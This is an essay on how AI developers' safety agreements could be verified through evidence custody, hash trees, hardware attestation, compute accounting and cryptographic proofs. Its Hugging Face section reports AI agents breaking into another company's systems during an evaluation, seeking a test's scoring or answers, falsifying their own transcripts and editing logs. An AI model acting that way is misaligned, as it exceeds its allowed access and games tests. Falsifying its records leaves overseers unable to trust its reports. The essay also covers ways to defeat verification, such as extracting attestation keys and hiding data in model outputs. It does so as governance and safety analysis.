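These weaknesses matter much less for promises about a company's conduct than for promises about a model's safety. With the right records, an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is safe can still check whether the company ran a test, waited 14 days or turned off a monitor. But evaluators can't yet establish whether a model is safe, so they can't verify a promise to resume work only when it is. Developers who want an enforceable agreement would do better to promise particular actions than to promise safety.

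### Employees who report what evaluators miss

An employee may know that the records an evaluator received are incomplete, or that a second training run exists. Talking to staff may be the most valuable part of an evaluator's access for detecting breaches. But if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. That may work for a technical question, but an employee who wants to report the company's misconduct is unlikely to come forward if the company has to be told.

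Employees have a good record of exposing corporate misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them and auditors 10 per cent. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. These figures cover only detected frauds, but they suggest that rewards make a considerable difference.

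An embedded evaluator could make reporting easier even without a reward, because employees would not have to find a journalist or a lawyer. In the earlier example, 20 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent. If the option of a confidential conversation with an on-site evaluator raised each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one report would be 46 per cent. The evaluator could then look for the run in the company's records, so the case would not rest on the employee's word and the employee might never have to be named.

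Current law protects only some of these employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the Act, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the matter. An engineer who allocates chips and notices an undeclared run might not qualify, and the Act does not list private evaluators among the protected recipients. Developers could close both gaps by promising in the agreement not to retaliate against any employee who talks to an evaluator.

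## Keeping the evidence with a third party

Suppose an evaluator inside a company sees a large undeclared training run in a log, takes notes, and asks for an explanation. When an arbitrator hears the case months later, the log shows several small runs, and the company claims that she misread a draft. Because the company kept the log the whole time, the arbitrator has to weigh her word against the company's document, even though she had excellent access.

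Custody of evidence would prevent this. It means holding records outside the control of the party they concern, so that the party cannot alter, destroy or withhold them. Custody also makes penalties more practical. The earlier estimate that a penalty must be about 3.5 times the gain from a breach was based on evidence surviving in 90 per cent of detected breaches. If a company controls its own records and evidence survives in only 30 per cent of detected breaches, the chance of a penalty falls from 0.288 to 0.096, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

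### Three kinds of deposit

In a full deposit, the developer sends a readable copy of each record to a custodian as soon as the record exists. The custodian can show that copy to anyone allowed to see it under the agreement, even if the developer later changes or deletes its own.

Alternatively, the developer can keep its records and deposit only cryptographic commitments with the custodian. Each commitment is a short code computed from a record using a standard procedure called a hash function. The same record always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same code. When the developer later produces a record, anyone can recompute the code and compare. But the custodian can't supply a record that the developer has deleted or refuses to show, so the agreement should treat failure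 to produce a matching record as a breach in itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation.

In a sealed escrow, the developer deposits an encrypted copy of the record with a custodian, and somebody other than the custodian holds the key. The agreement states when the key-holder may open the copy, for example when a record no longer matches its code, when the developer refuses to show an evaluator something within the agreed scope, or when an arbitrator orders it.

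Because packages in escrow are sealed, a developer could deposit meaningless data for years. An embedded evaluator can guard against this by opening a few packages at random on the developer's premises and comparing them with the developer's live systems. If 5 per cent of the packages are bad and the evaluator opens ten a month, the chance of finding at least one bad package is about 40 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent within six months.

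A pacing agreement would probably need a mixture of all three. The table gives one plausible set of terms, with illustrative periods.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Form of deposit | Kept for | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and training logs | Whether a run exceeded a limit | Daily commitment and sealed copy | Five years | Key-holders, at the request of an evaluator or arbitrator |
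| Test transcripts | Whether a test took place and how the model behaved | Sealed copy, since some contain dangerous information | Three years after the model's retirement | Key-holders, for an evaluator cleared to read them |
| Model fingerprints | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Commitment only | Life of the agreement | All parties may see the code; the model stays with the developer |
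| Incident records | What happened and when the company knew | Full deposit within a day of the first alert | Five years, or until any dispute ends | The evaluator at once; other parties receive only the findings |

A model fingerprint is a code computed from the model's weights. Comparing fingerprints could have shown that the released version of GPT-4 differed from the audited one. But even slight further training changes the code, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the model changed in a way that matters.

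Records need to be kept long enough for someone to suspect a breach and for the dispute that follows to be settled. Storage is cheap, at least for text. If a transcript of an AI agent's work has five million tokens (word fragments) of about four bytes each, 50,000 such transcripts take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### Four days of logs in a hash tree

A developer can deposit a single code that covers all its records. To produce it, the developer combines the records' individual codes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. Computer scientists call this structure a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and they call the last code its root.

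Real codes are typically 64 characters long, but a toy version with two-digit codes shows how the tree works. Suppose the logs for four days have the codes 12, 47, 85 and 31. The combined code for two logs is the last two digits of 3 times the first code plus 7 times the second. Days one and two give 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so their combined code is 65. The table shows the rest of the calculation, and what happens if someone later edits the log for day three so that its code becomes 86.

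| | Original logs | Day three altered |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of the four logs | 12, 47, 85, 31 | 12, 47, 86, 31 |
| Days one and two combined | 65 | 65 |
| Days three and four combined | 72 | 75 |
| Root | 99 | 20 |

The developer deposits only the root, 99. If an arbitrator later asks for the log of day three, the developer hands it over with two neighbouring codes: 31 for day four, and 65 for days one and two together. The arbitrator computes 85 from the log, combines it with 31 to get 72, and combines 65 with 72 to get 99. The log therefore matches the deposit, and the arbitrator has not seen the other three logs. A year of daily logs needs only nine neighbouring codes, and a million records need only 20.

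A forger could beat the toy version in about 100 attempts, because it has only 100 possible codes. A 64-character code has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

The developer should add a long random number to each record before computing its code. Otherwise, someone who knows the few entries a log can contain could compute the code for each and see which one matches. The developer also has to deposit the root promptly. If it deposits one root a month, it has up to a month to rewrite the logs behind each root before depositing it.

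The tree proves that a record hasn't changed since the deposit. It doesn't prove that the record was true or that the developer left nothing out. If an engineer enters 10^26 operations for a run that used 10^28, the tree preserves the false figure. If the company has a second cluster of chips that keeps no log, the tree is still complete and consistent. Numbering the logs would reveal a missing day but not a missing cluster. To look for a missing cluster, a verifier needs an independent total to compare the logs with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this kind of compute accounting, in which the declared work must leave too few spare chip-hours for a violation.

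Baker and colleagues suggest a low-tech way to check whether records are true. The developer puts its declarations on a computer that both sides supervise. Employees privately read the ones about their own work and can then report any falsehoods they spot. The verifier takes away only a hash, which it can use to check whether the developer made the same declarations elsewhere.

A commitment makes lying harder even if no one checks it. The developer has to choose any false figure at the time, before it knows what an employee, a power bill or a cloud provider's invoice will later show, and it can't change the figure afterwards.

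### Dividing the key among five trustees

Whoever holds the only key to an escrow can open it improperly, lose the key, or refuse to use it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

To let any three of five trustees recover a key, the developer hides it in a curve of the form f(x) = k + ax + bx², where k is the key and a and b are random numbers. Each trustee receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two points don't, because many curves of this form pass through them.

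Suppose the key is 6, a is 4 and b is 3, and all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The trustees' shares, f(1) to f(5), are then 13, 9, 11, 2 and 16. The first three trustees can recover the key from the formula 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 39 − 27 + 11 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. Two trustees alone would find all 17 possible keys equally consistent with their shares. The method is the same for a real key, which is a number with dozens of digits.

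Requiring three of five trustees to open the escrow balances the risk of an improper opening against the risk of a blocked one. If each trustee independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt and can open the escrow improperly is about 0.9 per cent. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable or unwilling when needed, the chance that too few remain to open it is also about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would almost eliminate improper openings but raise the chance of a blocked one to 41 per cent.

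When records are opened, the complete key briefly exists in one place. The developer should therefore use a new key each day, so that opening one day's records doesn't expose the rest.

### How custody has worked and failed elsewhere

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals on containers of nuclear material and leaves cameras in the buildings where states keep it. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have unique scratches inside the cap, which staff record before use and compare afterwards. The arrangement also protects the inspected side. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors check the logs of monitoring devices on site under the facility owner's supervision. Drawing on IAEA practice, they suggest that data centre owners could inspect a random sample of the devices for hidden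 functions.

The IAEA's experience also shows how custody can fail. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The IAEA knew almost immediately, but that did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In Iran, the problem was who held the evidence. From February 2021, Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep recording but held on to the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. After apparent sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj that June, Iran showed inspectors the remains of the cameras there, but one destroyed camera's storage unit was missing. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced. A developer that stores its own sealed records would leave the other parties in much the same position as the IAEA.

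Chemical weapons inspectors protect evidence by dividing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may keep part of any sample inspectors take on its territory, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. If the state accuses the inspectors of tampering, it can test its own portion.

After the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, inspectors couldn't reach the site safely. They relied on samples that other people had collected, and couldn't vouch for how the samples had been handled before they received them. Syria and Russia cited this gap when they attacked the findings. But samples that the Syrian government itself supplied also contained sarin, and it was hard to claim that the government's opponents had tampered with those. Developers could get similar protection by giving copies of the same log to a custodian and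 an evaluator, so that nobody could alter one copy without making it differ from the others.

Certificate Transparency is the largest working system of hash trees. Browsers use certificates issued by several companies to confirm that a website is genuine. Issuers record the certificates in public logs built as hash trees, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that don't appear in them. In 2015 Google found that one of these logs contained a certificate for google.com that Symantec, an issuer, had created without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Because the logs were outside Symantec's control, Google could show that Symantec's first report was incomplete.

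Hash trees do not tolerate errors, however. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a log run by DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. The entries no longer matched the published root, and DigiCert had to close the log to new entries. A similar fault could make an honest developer look guilty, so parties should keep at least two copies.

Software escrow is closest to the sealed arrangement. A business that depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Deposits sometimes turn out to be out of date or missing a component needed to run the program, so agents offer to test them in advance. Release can also be slow, because many contracts give the supplier a set number of days to object, and if it does, the agent waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide. An AI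 developer in breach would have a strong reason to object, so the agreement should let trustees open the records while the dispute continues, perhaps showing them only to the arbitrator.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these ideas because several parties had records of it and outsiders later tried to reconstruct what happened.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which reached its systems between 11 and 13 July. When it announced the break-in on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, fuller account, in which Hugging Face describes recovering about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) that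 the agents had used. No safety agreement obliged anyone to keep those logs.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings of unusual behaviour by its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and preserved its storage. It resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. A third alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found that details in the two companies' records matched.

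Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done and inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to a test. Three outside researchers who read the agents' recorded reasoning at OpenAI concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Someone deciding what the developer should have foreseen would want to know which account was right, and OpenAI held the record of the agents' reasoning.

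Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. They had planned a single two-day visit but made three visits.

| Visit | What the researchers had to work with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | First about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' messages to one another; then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, late on the last day | Little time to study the full set, and doubt about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
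| 5–6 August | The same roughly 285 transcripts, with explanations from staff | About 70 per cent of the relevant agent activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all, most of them chosen by a simple search | Slightly less than 10 per cent of the activity |

Between the first two visits, the researchers asked for a broader set of data but said they could continue without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because assembling the data would take considerably longer. The researchers learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only from the third set of data.

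Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI was hiding transcripts, and it invited the researchers back twice. But a less cooperative company could have ended the investigation after the first visit, leaving the researchers to base their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

They discovered the gap by checking one record against another. They picked messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. In the final set, they traced 99 out of 100 messages to agents whose transcripts they had, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that those agents wrote at least about 95 per cent of the messages. An agreement between developers could require this kind of check by having companies deposit records of the same activity from two different systems.

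The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved. They had only OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI had copied the agents' messages on 20 July, 12 days after the first was sent. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered or deleted messages in the meantime, but couldn't rule it out. The researchers also used AI agents for most of their reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

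The terms of the investigation excluded other questions, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. The review period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, so the reviewers could determine little about the first two alerts.

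Custody would have helped with some of this. If an agreement had required OpenAI to deposit its incident records within a day of the first alert, an outsider would have had June records two weeks before the intrusion reached Hugging Face's systems. Daily commitments would also have shown whether anyone changed a message after that day's deposit.

The falsified transcripts are a harder problem, because a commitment made the same evening would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the researchers received, because OpenAI had recorded those through a separate mechanism. A third-party custodian would similarly protect records from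 the company by keeping them out of its reach.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. That is possible only if the developer keeps the exact model. OpenAI moved the models from this incident into restricted storage. A fingerprint of each model, deposited at the time, would let a later investigator confirm that it was the same one. A reader commenting on the copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, takes flight recorders to its own laboratory, so the airline does not choose which recordings it hears.

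### Objections to depositing records

Developers treat much of their information as secret. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted even the number of times the agents' working environments had reset, calling it intellectual property. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a similar tradeoff between states, where the openness needed to prove compliance may make the inspected side less secure. They propose a data centre, inspected by both sides, that could run agreed checks on confidential records without exposing them. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

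Commitments and sealed copies reveal nothing until the trustees open a record. The evaluator can then read it on the company's premises and tell the other parties only whether the company stayed within its limit. This wouldn't satisfy a developer that objects to any outsider reading its training logs, but such a developer could hardly accept an embedded evaluator either.

A central store of every developer's records would also attract thieves. The best protection is to leave the most valuable things out of it, so developers keep the model weights and deposit only fingerprints of them. To read a sealed record, a thief would have to break into the store and also obtain three trustees' shares of the key. The parties should still delete old deposits on schedule, because better methods of breaking encryption might one day make a stolen copy readable.

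Lawyers may object that some records are privileged. OpenAI says the outside experts it used in responding to the incident, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers. American law protects confidential communications with lawyers and much of what they prepare for litigation. But in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report its lawyers had commissioned from a security firm, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Logs that a developer creates and deposits every day in the normal course of business should therefore fall outside the privilege, though a lawyer's memo about them would usually stay protected.

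Depositing records would also leave a developer more exposed in lawsuits, mainly because it could no longer routinely delete old logs before anyone sued. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could try to obtain the deposited records, but they could ask the developer for the same records directly.

Personal data poses a more technical difficulty, because some logs contain customers' conversations or employees' names, and European law gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have their data erased. With a hash tree, the developer can delete a record and the random number added to it, leaving only a code that nobody can realistically connect to a person, and the rest of the tree still works. An evaluator should approve each deletion, because a developer might otherwise use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence. Most records relevant to a pacing agreement concern chips and training runs, so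 the parties could leave customers' conversations out of most deposits. American aviation law also limits how sensitive evidence is used to protect pilots' privacy. The NTSB can use cockpit recordings in an investigation but may not publish the audio.

A developer may influence the custodian, especially if the custodian depends on it for income. The custodian could lose a deposit, accept one late, or give it a false date. Publishing the roots would prevent false dating. From 1995 the company Surety printed a weekly hash of its customers' records in *The New York Times*, so anyone who wanted to backdate a record would have had to change old copies of the newspaper. Developers could instead send each day's root to all the other parties. A second custodian in another country would guard against loss and against seizure by one government.

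Neither the developer nor its rivals should appoint a majority of the five trustees. A developer that appoints three can keep its records from ever being opened, and rivals that appoint three can read them whenever they like. One solution is to have the developer appoint one trustee, its rivals another, and a neutral body the other three.

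## Checking compliance with cryptography and hardware

Custody establishes what a developer claimed and when, but not whether the claim was true. An embedded evaluator can check this, but rivals must then trust her judgement, and the developer must show her its most valuable secrets. Researchers are working on technical checks that require less trust from both sides. Ideally, the developer could not fake the result, and the verifier would learn only whether the developer had followed the rule.

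### Four things to check

Suppose a developer declares that its data centre carried out one training run of 8 × 10^26 operations, below an agreed limit of 10^27, and spent the rest of its time answering customers' queries. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. It has to establish that:

- the declared work took place as described;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
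- the data centre did no other large job;
- the developer has no other large stock of chips, whether in one place or scattered.

If all four are true, the developer cannot have committed a large breach. But a developer that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If three checks each detect 90 per cent of breaches and the fourth detects 20 per cent, the developer faces a 20 per cent risk of being caught, and improving the other three would not raise that risk.

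"Large" here means thousands of advanced AI chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues wrote about treaties and assume that a government could order chip designers, cloud companies and developers to work together to deceive a foreign inspector. A single company can rarely arrange that, so some methods that would fail against a state may be good enough for an agreement between companies.

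### Chips that sign a record of what they run

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip or secure computer about what code or workload it ran. It is already on sale as part of confidential computing, which lets customers rent a machine without its owner being able to read their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that joins an Intel processor to NVIDIA's AI chips. It works roughly as follows:

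1. The processor sets aside a block of encrypted memory that the machine's ordinary operating system cannot read or alter.
2. The AI chips start in a confidential mode, with encrypted links to the processor and to one another.
3. The hardware computes a code from the software it loads and signs that code with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. A distant party checks the signatures and compares the code with that of software it has approved.
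5. The AI chips release the keys needed for the work only if the checks succeed.

In a developer agreement, the approved software could include a record-keeper. Baker and colleagues suggest that it sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, data and code the job used. A developer might delete a certificate to hide a job, so the chip would also count the certificates with a counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 212 and the developer hands over 211 certificates, one is missing.

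However, manufacturers designed this technology mainly to protect cloud customers from prying administrators and hackers. A verifier has to guard against the data center's owner, who can open the machines at leisure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its memory. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to the properties of large generative models, also excludes attacks that involve tapping the memory connections or swapping the AI chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 chip doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between chips, though the later B100 does both.

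These exclusions matter in practice. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that an attacker could use the keys to pass off unprotected AI chips as protected ones. A developer with such a key could sign any certificate, including a false one.

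Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Cameras and surprise inspections would be much cheaper and would make it harder for a developer to tamper with its machines unnoticed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access "remains substantial but is narrowing".

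Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer. That may be acceptable when NVIDIA vouches for chips it sold to OpenAI, but Google designs its own AI chips and would be vouching for itself.

### Counting the computing power

Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other side, by checking whether the declared jobs explain all the work that the developer's chips did.

This starts with a registry of chips, their owners and their locations. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The next step is to estimate what the chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could apply to each customer:

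operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The main difficulty is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose 100,000 chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second train a model for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations, which is under the limit of 10^27. At 55 per cent, the same chips perform about 1.07 × 10^27 operations in the same time, which exceeds the limit.

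Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the developer worked about as efficiently as anyone could. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed at that efficiency and asks about the rest. But if the verifier believes that 40 per cent is the best achievable figure and the developer has secretly reached 50 per cent, the developer can finish its declared work in 80 per cent of the time the verifier calculates. Over a year, this would free 175 million chip-hours on the 100,000 chips, enough for about 7.9 × 10^26 hidden operations. The developer could complete a secret run at the limit in about 15 months. If the verifier guards against this by assuming a very high efficiency, an honest developer with less efficient software won't be able to account for all its hours.

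Power meters provide a second estimate, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. The number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of work, the temperature and the cooling, so a meter alone can't give an exact count. The pattern of power use over time may also distinguish one job from another. Baker and colleagues consider this promising but warn that a developer might disguise a job by imitating the expected pattern.

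The traffic between chips is more revealing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text queries send out comparatively little. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for text answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This limit could be enforced without inspecting the developer's code, though someone would have to guard the cables.

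*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A gateway device rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry hidden messages, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry messages either, and sends the verifier only hashes of the contents. Optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the verifier and let the verifier confirm that nobody has altered them. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer must supply the original data to a secure facility for checking.

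The design has a serious leak because a developer could hide information in its model's ordinary answers. Current methods of checking answers still allow about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could send out about 40 million hidden bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The device also can't stop a forbidden job from running inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but they have not yet tested the full design in hardware.

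### Re-running samples of a training record

A developer could produce a plausible record of training that never happened, or that happened differently. The most direct test is to repeat some of the work. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) built a scheme for overseeing large training runs on this idea, with chips that occasionally log the state of the model they are training. The basic check has four steps:

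1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and deposits a commitment to each, as well as to the data and code.
2. After the deposit, the parties choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and repeats the recorded training.
4. It compares the result with the later checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

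The verifier doesn't need to repeat much. If a fraction p of the segments is false and it checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 random checks will catch at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the smallest share of false segments the verifier wants to catch, and hardly at all on the length of the record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are misreported, 3,200 checks would catch the misreporting with 96 per cent probability.

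Dividing the training into more segments reduces the computation needed for each check but requires more storage. If a run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the training. With a million segments, they repeat only 0.03 per cent, but the developer has to keep a million checkpoints, which would take up a million terabytes if each were one terabyte.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false step. A developer could join the first half of one training record to the second half of another, so that only the transition is false. In a record of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would catch it only 3 per cent of the time. The remedy is to test every segment in a way that takes little compute, such as by looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

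A developer could also train a model in some other way and then construct data that leads to it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this by requiring the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. It also checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it had supposedly just seen, as real models tend to. Baker and colleagues regard these defences as powerful but say they have had only limited testing. They also point out that training code could copy in finished weights hidden in the "data", so the verifier has to examine the code too. Random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

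Later work has made it easier to repeat a computation exactly. Two runs of the same program on AI chips can differ slightly because the chips add numbers in a different order, and someone cheating could hide small changes among these differences. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab showing that a model can produce identical results each time it runs under fixed conditions. They also cite software released in April 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which achieves this on a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

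None of this helps if the forbidden training took place on undeclared machines. Every segment in the declared record is then genuine, so p is zero and the verifier will find no false segment, however many checks it makes.

To find undeclared machines, a verifier has to trace the chips through the records of sellers, landlords and electricity suppliers, since a company must buy or rent its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total computing use to the US government or to accredited auditors twice a year. These reports would expose many rented clusters, but a breach that began just after one report would go unreported for half a year. In the earlier model of a self-enforcing agreement, that is the longest delay the agreement could withstand when the gain from breach is large.

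Registries also have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could be used to violate an agreement. Harack and colleagues note that the best graphics chips are nearly as capable as AI chips. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so exempting small data centres may be risky.

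### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running a calculation to check it requires a secure place for the developer's data. With cryptography, a verifier can check the calculation without moving the data, revealing it, or repeating the work.

Most of the work in training a model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking the result of such a multiplication, which can take far less computation than the multiplication itself. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is wrong, each check exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 independent checks miss it less than once in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns in the usual way takes about 10^12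 multiplications, while the 20 checks together take about 6 × 10^9, or 0.6 per cent as many.

The verifier in this example can see all the numbers, which might be the model's weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to its weights and data, expresses the calculation as a very long list of equations, and produces a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy all of them. The verifier learns only that the calculation was correct. It need not trust any chip, but the developer must do much more computing.

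*VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both generate proofs for a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead certifies the outcome of training from a single evaluation of the model.

| System | What the developer proves | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
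| *VeriLoRA* | The calculations in fine-tuning models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | Under 4 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of fine-tuning | 17 to 31 seconds | About 0.008 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The outcome of training | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |

Checking a proof is already fast enough for any agreement, but producing the proofs is an obstacle because training consists of many steps. Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could then combine the 10,000 proofs into one in under nine minutes on four AI chips. But these times are for proofs that cover only the added weights, a task about ten times smaller than proving a full update, and for models far smaller than a frontier model.

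*zkLLMPoT* avoids this problem because the computation it requires does not grow with the number of training steps. It certified models with about a hundred times as many weights as the largest model handled by the earlier systems it was compared with. But because its proof does not cover the individual steps, it can't show how many there were, so it would not help enforce a limit on training compute. It seems better suited to claims about the finished model. Like every method that starts from a declared job, zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing about jobs the developer does not declare.

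### A data centre that both sides trust

For large models, a small data centre that neither side can abuse may be more practical. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the computers, so that it can trust the results, while the developer guards the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, so that its secrets stay inside. If necessary, a metal enclosure can block radio signals. Harack and colleagues propose a similar neutral facility, but the parties would build and secure it together.

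To have a training segment checked, the developer brings the encrypted checkpoints, data and code to the facility. The facility confirms that they match the hashes deposited earlier, repeats the segment, and releases a short answer, such as pass or fail. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a thousand of them would reveal at most a thousand bits about a one-terabyte model, which contains eight trillion bits.

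The tests can be fixed programs, or human or AI auditors can choose them. Both sides can inspect fixed programs in advance, but the programs may miss a trick that nobody anticipated. Human auditors can follow up on odd results, but they will remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might combine some of the advantages of both, because they could adapt their tests and the parties could erase their memory afterwards. AI assistants produced unreliable analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, so it would be unwise to let AI auditors decide a case alone.

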